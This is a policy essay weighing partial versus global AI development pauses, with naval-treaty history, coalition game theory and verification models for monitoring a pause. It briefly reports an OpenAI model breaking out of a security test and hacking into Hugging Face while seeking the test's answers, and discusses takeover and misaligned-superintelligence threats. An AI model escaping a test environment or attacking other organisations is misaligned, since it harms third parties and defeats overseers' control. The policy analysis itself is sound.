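A threshold is more likely when a single actor can cause the whole harm. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to cope with most misuse by criminals and terrorists, except with biological weapons, because one group with one good pathogen may be enough. An agreement covering 80 percent of the models that could help design such a weapon would leave attackers the other 20 percent. The same goes for superintelligence if any project that builds it endangers everyone. MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause would gain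 about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They think a global halt could last for decades. Anyone assessing an agreement can check such estimates by tracking how far the nearest outsider is behind the members, since a partial agreement is more useful when that gap is wider.

MIRI's own position is less absolute than a pure threshold. MIRI writes that a five-year pause, for example, might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It also proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. *Additional research for Plan A* similarly invites work on plans that would be less desirable but easier to put into practice.

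If something dangerous builds up while the agreement is in force, and the agreement has a real chance of failing, that would be evidence of a harmful middle. Chips are the obvious example, and governments can count them. A change in who does the work would also be evidence. If a loosely enforced rule leads careful developers to stop while careless ones continue, the average project becomes more dangerous even though there are fewer projects. Hiring records and the remaining developers' safety budgets would show whether this is happening.

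An agreement's benefit can depend on its coverage in different ways for different dangers, which a single score would hide. For example, mandatory security testing may reduce cyberattacks in proportion to its coverage and do almost nothing about superintelligence.

### The case for a global limit or nothing

Amadori (2026), in *The Three Filters*, comes close to a pure threshold. He works for the campaign group ControlAI but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence fails at least one of three filters:

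1. **All-out war between nuclear superpowers.** A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence will attack before its rival wins, and nothing reliably stops the escalation.
2. **Misaligned AI that kills everyone.** Developers under pressure make their systems only as safe as customers need, which is much less than a superintelligence requires.
3. **Nightmare singletons.** A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can permanently prevent any threat to its rule. Whoever controls a superintelligence could establish one, even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

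Competition drives all three. Since the winner of the race would gain an overwhelming advantage, each competitor has reason to cut corners and to sabotage or seize the others' projects. Amadori thinks humanity can get past the filters only if there is enough global coordination to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence, and people across society understand the danger well enough to judge what pace is in their interest.

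Even strict rules for releasing models fail by this standard. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2026 that frontier models should have to pass safety tests and audits before release, as aircraft do. Amadori replied that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that rules on deployment leave the race unchanged. He also did not think a coalition of democracies could solve the problem by taking the lead, since its members would still cut corners and the losing side would still have a reason to attack first.

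A plan can make survival more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the world has a 50 percent chance of avoiding war, a 20 percent chance of then avoiding a misaligned superintelligence and a 40 percent chance of then avoiding a permanent dictatorship. The chance of avoiding all three is 4 percent. A safety pact that raised the 20 percent chance to 30 percent would leave all three dangers in place, but it would raise the chance of survival by half, to 6 percent. A partial measure is useless only if it cannot raise any of the three chances, or if a chance it doesn't raise stays practically zero.

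Amadori argues that competition would undo any such improvement, which is the main point in dispute. His argument is persuasive against plans that leave the race untouched, such as a new alignment technique that every competitor uses to move faster. It is less persuasive against a pact that slows the two leaders without binding everyone else, because that would relieve some of the pressure he describes. He supports his claims about what states would do mainly by reasoning from their incentives, which makes a figure near zero hard to justify.

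His own solution would face the same pressure. A state that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world would be tempted to build it in secret under a global ban, and the temptation would last as long as the ban did. Supporters of a ban answer that governments aware of the danger would look for such projects, and that even a ban that eventually failed could delay superintelligence by decades. Supporters who make the second argument give up the strict threshold, because they treat delay as valuable in itself.

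### Why two similar pauses can deserve opposite verdicts

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI scaling, chip production and the relevant research at once. But he worried that campaigning for this might produce a partial pause instead, and he was unsure whether partial pauses were good. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

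Karnofsky described a partial measure that he thought was probably good. With broad public support, Congress would ban training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day, with the implicit aim of keeping the ban until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He would have welcomed this even with weak enforcement at first, no progress on enforcement abroad and no limits on chips or algorithms.

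He thought a different pause would be bad. A president would impose it by executive orders that the other party would probably overturn, enforcement would be patchy, and chips and algorithms could again improve. He had little confidence in either judgment.

The two pauses have almost identical provisions. Both restrict large training runs in one country, and both leave out chips and algorithms. They differ in how long they are likely to last and in what other governments would infer from them about the seriousness of the threat. Karnofsky feared that a short-lived pause would end in "extraordinarily fast progress", with a more intense international race. This is the same interaction Kokotajlo describes, and it does more harm the sooner people expect the pause to end, because developers then have strong reason to prepare for the restart.

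He also listed partial measures that he found much harder to judge. Researchers might move to countries without a pause, which is one form of leakage. Rules full of loopholes might work as an honour system, in which people worried about AI would leave the field and those who weren't would stay. Or regulators might restrict the release of models but not their training. In practice he preferred responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to pause if their models reach set levels of danger.

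The weak point in Karnofsky's favourable case is that the ban would apply only in the United States. MIRI estimates that the United States would lose its lead in about six months, while chips continued to accumulate. Karnofsky was counting on the ban to persuade other countries to act, but its text cannot guarantee that they would. Kokotajlo offers some support for Karnofsky's view. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers largely build on American progress, he expects that slowing the Americans would slow them as well. If he is right, the American lead would last longer than six months.

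### Less than a deal, or no limits at all

Two other groups of critics would reject both the MIRI draft and Plan A as goals. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution after the May summit in Beijing, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings of technical experts from both governments. The experts would exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. Neither side would negotiate or give anything up, and the talks would not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

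Supporters of a narrow agenda take as their model the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and each made the statement for its own reasons. Supporters also cite a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes.

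An exchange like this can do real good when developers lack safety knowledge. If Chinese engineers learn a better way to keep a model inside its test environment, they have every reason to use it, whatever the Americans do. But an exchange cannot help when competition is the obstacle, because a government that would delay a powerful model only if its rival did the same needs a promise from that rival. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out such bargains. They report that Chris McGuire, the former official quoted earlier, wants talks to work towards some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. McGuire has the better argument on racing, though MacCarthy and Schonander may be right that neither government would accept even modest constraints yet. Someone judging the offer could support the exchange without treating it as a substitute for a deal.

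McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare), welcome dialogue but object to binding limits as such. They argue that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to accept limits, because its rivals would use the time to catch up with it or overtake it. In their view, states cheat when their security is at stake, and authoritarian governments will not let a safety agreement bind them. Inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments would grant. Countries also disagree on what a "safe" or "aligned" system is.

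For those who think the ideal itself is harmful, an offer gets worse as it approaches the ideal. If the full MIRI draft would score −50, a proportional offer at 40 percent of its strength would score −20, and weakening it further would improve the score. Measuring the distance to the ideal more carefully would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the ideal is worth having.

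Several of these objections apply less to a limit on chips than to a rule about how models behave. Two governments can agree on a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP without agreeing on what "aligned" means. They can also agree that neither is bound once the other refuses inspection. Access remains a problem, since even MIRI's researchers expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips.

In January 2025, McBride and Thierer also played down the danger, citing research that found AI unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public after the model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours describes the hack as a search for the answers. These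 events make it harder to assume that having no limits does no harm, though they do not refute what McBride and Thierer wrote about biological weapons or show that China would keep a treaty.

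## Gaps: activities and parties left out

When an agreement restricts an activity, the people who wanted to do it look for the nearest thing still allowed. A developer under a cap on training may spend the money on running its models for longer, and a lab may move to a country that has not signed. Leakage is the share of restricted work that moves to activities the agreement does not cover or to parties outside it.

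Only work that moves because of the agreement counts as leakage. If a country outside the agreement would have trained a large model anyway, that model is part of the baseline. The model is a good reason to want the country as a member, but it does not reduce what the agreement achieves among those who signed.

### Battleships and cruisers

The best-known case of leakage between activities began just after the First World War, when the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large fleets against one another. The American plans alone would have produced 50 modern battleships. In November 1921, at a conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the naval powers stop building their largest warships and scrap many of those they had.

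The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. To comply, the United States gave up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

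Hughes also wanted to limit cruisers, which are smaller and faster, in the same proportions. Britain asked for 450,000 tons of them to protect its empire and offered the Americans 300,000 and the Japanese 250,000. The powers could not agree, so they settled for limiting each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that they set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

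Navies soon treated the maximum size as the minimum, because none would build a cruiser weaker than its rivals'. The historian Sadao Asada found that Japan led the world in designing these heavy cruisers and meant them as substitutes for battleships (cited in Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*).

The powers took eight years to close the gap. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to smaller warships, but France and Italy declined to attend and the other three powers failed to agree. In London in 1930, the powers limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But Japan's delegates walked out of the next round of talks on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

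The powers that signed the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty deliberately left the number of cruisers unlimited because they could not agree to stop building them, and they went on to build so many for the same reason. Readers of an AI agreement should therefore expect more activity to shift into an exemption that a party fought for than into one that nobody thought about.

### Was the treaty still worth having?

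Opinions of the treaty have changed over time. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May writes that commentators of the 1920s admired it as bold diplomacy, while those of the 1930s and 1940s dismissed it as wishful thinking. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote the first serious history in 1940, thought it had prevented an arms race but had also encouraged false hopes. In the 1970s the political scientist Hedley Bull used it as a warning for the SALT negotiators. Limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and he thought limits on intercontinental missiles alone could have a similar effect.

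Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, makes three main charges against the treaty:

- It mostly recorded decisions that governments had already made. Britain was cutting its navy on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister already thought his planned fleet unaffordable.
- It moved the competition into cruisers and other uncovered ships.
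- It slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might limit or scrap. Costlow cites the historian John Maurer, who argues that this delay gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before its opponents caught up.

The treaty's defenders start from the likely harm of a naval race. British leaders thought that entering one against the United States might be a bigger decision than going to war in 1914, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. They also feared that Washington would respond by demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debts. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), an advocacy piece, reports the naval historian John Jordan's argument that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all its members fairly well. An article from the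 U.S. Naval Institute (1991) also presents the interwar naval treaties as an example of mutual benefit.

Costlow's first charge weakens his third. If governments would have built few ships anyway, the treaty deserves little credit or blame for the restraint of the 1920s. Both charges can be right only if governments wanted more ships in the 1930s and the treaty then kept Britain and the United States from building them. That is possible, but Costlow also reports that American leaders sometimes did not build even up to the treaty limits, which suggests that domestic politics held them back more than the treaty did.

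The best-supported criticism of the treaty concerns cruisers, but a 10,000-ton cruiser was a much smaller threat than a 35,000-ton battleship, so cruiser building probably undid only part of the cut. The treaty was probably worth having in the 1920s. The case against it is stronger for the 1930s, when Britain and the United States kept hoping for further limits after Japan had lost interest in them.

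### What a compute cap leaves out

Algorithmic progress weakens an agreement's other limits as well as its cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that the largest cluster anyone could keep unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes cheating impractical. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about nine days.

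Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The paper raises this as a concern because inspectors would have time to lower the limits if improvement were steady.

Developers can also use more computation after training. A model may give better answers if it works through more steps before replying, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only initial training or also later training and use. A cap on initial training alone would encourage developers to move their chips to later training and use, much as shipyards moved from battleships to cruisers. The move would be quick because all three activities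 use largely the same chips.

The MIRI draft closes part of this gap. It counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its limits, and it allows no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's main ceiling. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but governments can try to limit how much people improve them.

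The draft does not cap the use of existing models. It explains that inspectors can tell whether someone is training a new model far more easily than they can tell what an existing one is being used for. It accepts this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anyone who relies on the draft today has to reassess that with current models. If a model can do useful AI research, a ban on training its successor does not stop people from using it to look for methods that need less training.

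Negotiators could add other measures to the threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues describe problems with each. Nobody has an objective measure of the quality of training data, and developers find it hard to predict a model's abilities before training it. Closing a gap can therefore mean replacing a clear rule with a vague one that covers more of the danger on paper.

### What a release rule leaves out

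A rule on public release applies only when a developer is about to give customers access to a model. Until then, the developer can train the model, test it and use it internally. Such a rule can help with dangers that depend on public access, such as criminals using a model to write malicious software. It does little to prevent theft of the model, escape during testing, or use of the model to build a more powerful one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face during a security test, when a rule on release would not have restrained it.

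Delaying a model's release can also increase its internal use. If a developer has set aside 60 percent of its chips to serve a new model to customers and must then wait 90 days, it has a strong incentive to use those chips for research in the meantime. Its next model may arrive sooner as a result. The delay would still give outside testers time to find flaws in the current model, so the rule could reduce misuse while intensifying the race. To prevent this, the agreement would have to apply from the model's first internal use, or limit how the developer may use the model during the wait.

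### Why countries stay outside

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so agreements must be self-enforcing, as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* explains. An agreement is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

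Suppose there are ten countries, and a precaution sets back the country that takes it by 10 units but benefits each of the ten, including that country, by 3 units. No country would take the precaution alone, because it would lose 10 units to gain 3. If three countries in an agreement decided together to take it, each would lose 10 and gain 9, which is still a net loss. If four did, each would lose 10 and gain 12.

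None of the four countries would leave, because the other three would then stop and the leaver would lose its profit of 2. A fifth country would not join either, because it gets 12 units for nothing outside the agreement and would net only 5 by joining (15 units minus a cost of 10). The agreement therefore stays at four members, a number that depends on the value of the precaution.

| Value of one country's precaution to each country | Stable number of members | Total gain under the agreement | Total gain if all ten took part |
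|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Everyone joins only in the first row, where cooperation brings little. Barrett proved a more general version of this result in *A Theory of International Co-operation*. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may be unsustainable among three countries or sustainable among 200, but a self-enforcing treaty can sustain it among some 200 countries only when the gains from cooperation are small.

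Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. In the middle row, a country that left a ten-member agreement while the others carried on would gain 7 units, since it would save 10 units by dropping the precaution and lose only the 3 units that its own precaution brings it. If it would also lose 2.1 units through retaliation and lost goodwill, that would be enough to keep it in an agreement requiring 30 percent of the precaution. Ten countries taking 30 percent of the precaution would gain 60 units in total, compared with 80 from four countries taking all of it. With a penalty of 3.5 units, the ten could agree on half the precaution and gain 100. Whether a broad, shallow agreement is better than a narrow, deep one therefore depends on how much a country would lose by leaving.

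Treaties on plant pests show a similar trade-off. According to FAO, the worldwide convention had 81 signatories but was weaker than the regional agreements. Under one regional agreement, a committee could decide by majority vote to recommend measures against plant imports, and members had to do their best to apply them.

Frontier AI differs from Barrett's examples in two ways. Few countries can build the most capable models, so even an agreement with few members could cover most of the activity. But countries may be more tempted to stay out, because a country outside an AI pact might overtake the members, whereas staying out of a pollution treaty mainly saves money.

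### Changing the incentive to join

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until a set number of countries, or certain named countries, have joined. If the agreement in the middle row required all ten countries to join, each would either gain 20 units by signing or get nothing, so all would sign.

The clause works only if the countries believe it. Once nine countries had signed, each could gain 17 units by going ahead without the tenth. The tenth might therefore expect them to rewrite the clause, leaving it with 27 units without having to sign. It might also demand a payment for its signature. In an AI agreement, a clause requiring the United States and China to join would be more believable than one requiring every country, because each of the two would have good reason not to go ahead without the other. The clause would also have to release the members if either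 country left, so that it kept protecting them after the agreement took effect.

Trade measures make it expensive to stay out of an agreement. If losing trade with the members cost an outsider more than 7 units, all ten countries in the example could agree on the full precaution and gain 200 units. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in this way. Such a threat is credible only if the members can bear their own share of the lost trade, which is easier when they control something that outsiders need and cannot buy elsewhere.

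### How MIRI would treat non-members

For frontier AI, the item to control is the chip. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Regulators would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave.

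This changes the choice outsiders face in Barrett's model. There, they can enjoy a cleaner atmosphere without signing, but under the draft they would have to join to get the chips. They could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, although members could end that access too.

The supply chain makes the threat plausible. In a post on the problem of non-members, MIRI points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies dominate the special memory the processors need. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. China is working on its own version of each step, so chip controls would be much weaker if it stayed outside the agreement. Taiwan's status makes signing difficult, so the draft suggests that it declare itself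 bound and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Non-members could do harm even without large numbers of chips. They could hire researchers away from member countries, undercut members' companies by skipping safety costs, host secret projects for members, or improve algorithms until a small cluster was enough. The MIRI researchers would answer the last three partly with intelligence gathering and bans on importing AI services from non-members. Against the loss of researchers, they propose:

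- rules that forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world
- a risk of arrest for researchers who move abroad to continue such work
- paid posts in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive to hire away
- asylum for people who report violations

If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that members might still act against it later.

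The plan's economic measures are much more convincing than military threats against a nuclear-armed state, because they rely on goods that the members control. The draft's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard complete coverage is. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them despite sanctions. Many people would consider four failures a good record for a nuclear treaty, but MIRI considers a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so it cannot accept even one. In its post, MIRI still argues that partial adoption can work if the coalition is strong enough to find and stop outsiders' projects, but it concedes that a pause without global coverage would leave some risk.

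### How much coverage is enough

A judge can put leakage into a short calculation. Suppose an agreement covers 80 percent of a dangerous activity and halves it there, which cuts the total by 40 points out of 100. If 30 percent of that cut leaks, 12 points of activity reappear elsewhere and 28 points of the cut remain. If the leaked activity is also twice as dangerous, perhaps because less careful people now do it in secret, those 12 points do as much harm as 24, and only 16 remain. At 50 percent leakage, nothing remains. In general:

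net cut = coverage × reduction × (1 − leakage × relative danger)

The agreement does net harm if leakage multiplied by relative danger exceeds one. If leaked work is no more dangerous than the original, leakage makes the agreement harmful only if more work appears outside it than stops inside it. If leaked work is three times as dangerous, leakage of just over a third is enough.

Leakage usually falls as coverage rises, because the work has fewer places to go. In the next table, the assumed leakage rate is one and a half times the uncovered share, which gives 30 percent at 80 percent coverage, as before. Leaked work is again assumed to be twice as dangerous.

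| Coverage | Cut before leakage | Leakage | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 30 | 60 percent | −6 |
| 70 percent | 35 | 45 percent | 3.5 |
| **80 percent** | **40** | **30 percent** | **16** |
| 90 percent | 45 | 15 percent | 31.5 |
| 100 percent | 50 | 0 percent | 50 |

Raising coverage from 80 to 90 percent nearly doubles the net cut, so the last large party to join may be worth more than its share of the activity. Below about 67 percent coverage, the agreement is worse than having no agreement.

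To turn this into a minimum condition, one whose failure is enough to reject the agreement, the judge also needs to know how large the agreement's downsides are. If inspections and lost benefits count for 10 points against it, the net cut must be at least 10 points, which requires coverage of about 76 percent. The agreement in the example passes, but if leaked work is three times as dangerous, the requirement rises to about 83 percent and the same agreement fails. A judge who cannot tell which figure is right should either insist on 83 percent or ask for terms that reduce leakage, such as controls on chip exports.

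The two uncertain inputs, leakage and relative danger, can be investigated to some extent. Leakage is likely to be high if the same people and equipment can do the uncovered work, as with chips that can both train and run models. It is likely to be lower if the work needs a new data centre in a country that cannot buy chips. Relative danger depends on who would take over the work, how careful they are and whether anyone could watch them.

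When one developer could cause the whole disaster, the judge should base the condition on how far behind the strongest outsider is, not on a percentage. One indicator is the lag of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Epoch AI put that lag at about four months in 2026.

That figure can overstate outsiders' strength, because a country that can download a model may be unable to build the next one, and because some of the best open models come from Chinese companies that a US–China agreement would cover. If outsiders were four months behind and could keep up their pace on their own, a halt by the members would delay the next dangerous model by only about four months. Anyone judging the agreement who needs a delay of at least a year should therefore require it to cover every developer less than a year behind the leaders, or to deny those left out the chips they would need to catch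 up.

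## Whether cheating would be found in time

A member of an agreement can break it in secret, even if the text covers every dangerous activity and every serious developer. The other members are protected only if they find out while they can still respond. They most need to worry about a breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before others can react. Their response window runs from the start of the breakout to the point at which a response would come too late.

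### Certain, adequate or effective

Some people judging an agreement want to be certain that nobody is cheating. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) thinks this is too much to ask even for nuclear weapons, because nobody could certify with complete confidence that no illegal warhead exists anywhere. Even though inspectors in Iraq had unlimited access and Scud missiles are large, it took a long time to convince people that the country had none. Anyone who insists on certainty will reject every agreement, and some people may insist on it for that reason. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification, disputes on the subject "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all".

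American governments of the 1970s used a looser standard, "adequate" verification. They accepted that they would miss small violations, provided they could detect any large enough to affect the military balance. Conservatives objected that this excused too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited Soviet violations that it considered militarily significant, including a new intercontinental missile and missile-tracking radar. But significance is hard to judge. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

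The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, one of its arms control advisers, defined this in 1988. If the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect it early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The difference from the older standard was partly one of emphasis, since President Carter's officials had also promised to catch dangerous cheating in time. But Nitze's wording makes the test explicitly one of time:

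time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs

Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a secret training programme, and the other side needs two more months to restart its own. The agreement passes if the cheater needs 15 months to gain a decisive lead but fails if it needs nine, even though the inspectors find the programme in both cases. American negotiators applied the same idea to Iran when they sought at least a year's warning before it could make enough material for a bomb.

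The time it takes to decide on a response is easy to neglect. Ifft thinks responses to violations are probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A government may learn of a violation early enough to act, then spend the remaining time arguing about what to do.

Checks also have to last as long as the promise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The ban had no end date, but inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the last of the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the treaty as vulnerable to violation once inspections ended. The United States later accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in August 2019.

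### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-known ban with no inspections or other checks on compliance. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

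The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Ifft notes that other countries learned of the illegal production through this leak. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much more about the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. By Nitze's standard the convention had failed completely, because the violation had lasted for most of two decades.

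The case against the ban is that it gave honest members false comfort. They might have spent more on vaccines and defences if they had expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and their own restraint made the Soviet weapons more valuable.

However, the United States gave up very little under the convention. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years earlier, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Without the convention, the United States would probably still have had no biological weapons in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union might well have built its programme. The convention did make such weapons illegitimate. Yeltsin was therefore admitting to a crime when he acknowledged the Soviet programme, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons.

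The convention was probably worth having, mainly because its members would hold back whether or not everyone else did. An AI pause would lack this advantage, because a country that stopped training while its rival secretly continued could lose something it had no other way to protect. A pause therefore needs checks that the convention did not need.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspicious events. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that the checks would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Members never adopted the protocol, and the convention still has no inspectors.

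### Checks that reveal too much

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general explanation for failures of this kind. They argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show that a country is complying can also threaten its security, since what inspectors learn may help the other side attack it.

Inspections meant to catch cheating on AI can also leak a country's secrets. An inspector who counts chips learns where the data centres are, and a country that wants to stop its rival could use that information to bomb or sabotage them. An inspector who reads training records may learn how to build a better model, which would help a country that wants to catch up.

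Engineers can sometimes design inspections that prove a fact without revealing secrets. Ifft describes an "information barrier" for inspecting nuclear warheads, a closed box that measures an object's radiation, stores nothing and shows only a green or red light. The inspector learns whether the object is a warhead but nothing about its design. A similar device might protect the contents of a training run, but no device can hide the location of a building from the people who inspect it. Negotiators therefore have more scope to keep AI companies' methods secret than the locations of their data centres.

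### A pause that two rivals can check

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how much checking a pause would need and whether both sides would pay for it. The paper considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that have stopped advancing their AI but could each resume in secret. Gan chose the payoffs, costs and probabilities to illustrate how the parts of an agreement fit together, so the resulting dates are not forecasts.

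Each country values survival at 1 unit and strategic control at another 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 units, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
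| It advances and the other keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting and the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a shared pause.

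Now suppose both countries pay for monitoring, which may uncover a secret programme at any moment. If it does so in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the probability of timely discovery is *q*, the cheater's expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Once *q* reaches about 32 percent, cheating is no better than complying, which yields 2.5.

The chance of discovery depends on the intensity of monitoring and on the length of the response window. With *m* findings a month on average and a window of *w* months, it is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore:

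*m* = 0.383 / *w*

With a 12-month window, monitors need to make about 0.032 findings a month, so they would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme. Even this slow rate makes cheating a bad bet on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Cost limits how much monitoring the countries will buy. Monitoring at a rate of one finding a month would cost each country 27 units. Neither will pay more than the 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 units it gains from the agreement, so they will buy at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

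### Why time runs out

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, although the follower is only six months behind. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. As the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped, it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

During the pause both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap sooner. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year of compliance, 7.1 after 18 months and 5.7 after two years. The time needed falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of compliance. At month 24 the two countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter each other, but each would then get only 0.70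 units, compared with 1.0 from racing.

Under this model, an agreement needs twice as much monitoring after two years as on its first day. The 1987 missile treaty instead ended its inspections once the visible work was done. Someone who tracked only the gap between the two countries' AI models would see no reason to add inspectors.

The next table shows the last month in which the pause can hold, depending on the price of monitoring and on how long a country needs to restart its programme.

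| Cost of monitoring | Restarts at once | Restarts after 1 month | Restarts after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| **Gan's main example** | **18.9** | **14.8** | **10.9** |
| Double | never | never | never |

The 31.8 figure is a different kind of limit. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and from month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause ended on schedule.

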